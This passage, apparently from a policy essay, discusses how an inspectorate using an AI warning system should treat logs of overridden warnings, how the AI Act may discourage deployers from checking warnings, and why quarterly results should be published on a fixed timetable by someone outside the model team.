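This reply has limits, because some logs will show that an official ignored strong evidence for no good reason, and the department may then have to pay compensation. The department therefore can't honestly promise its staff that the log will never be used against them. Before the first warning, it should promise them in writing that an ordinary mistake, honestly recorded, will not lead to discipline.

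The AI Act may give deployers another incentive not to check warnings. A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk, as the Act defines it, must inform the provider and the supervising authority and suspend use of the system. An inspectorate that never checks the system's warnings is less likely to find such a reason. Deliberately avoiding checks might breach the duty to monitor the system, but a regulator would have to show that the instructions for use required those checks.

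A fixed timetable makes publishing the results harder to avoid. If the inspectorate has announced that it will publish each quarter's results nine months after the warnings, people will notice when a set is missing. The results for July 2026 would be due on 1 April 2027, and should include the misses and the cases with unknown outcomes. Someone outside the team that runs the model should publish them, so that the team can't delay a bad quarter's results.
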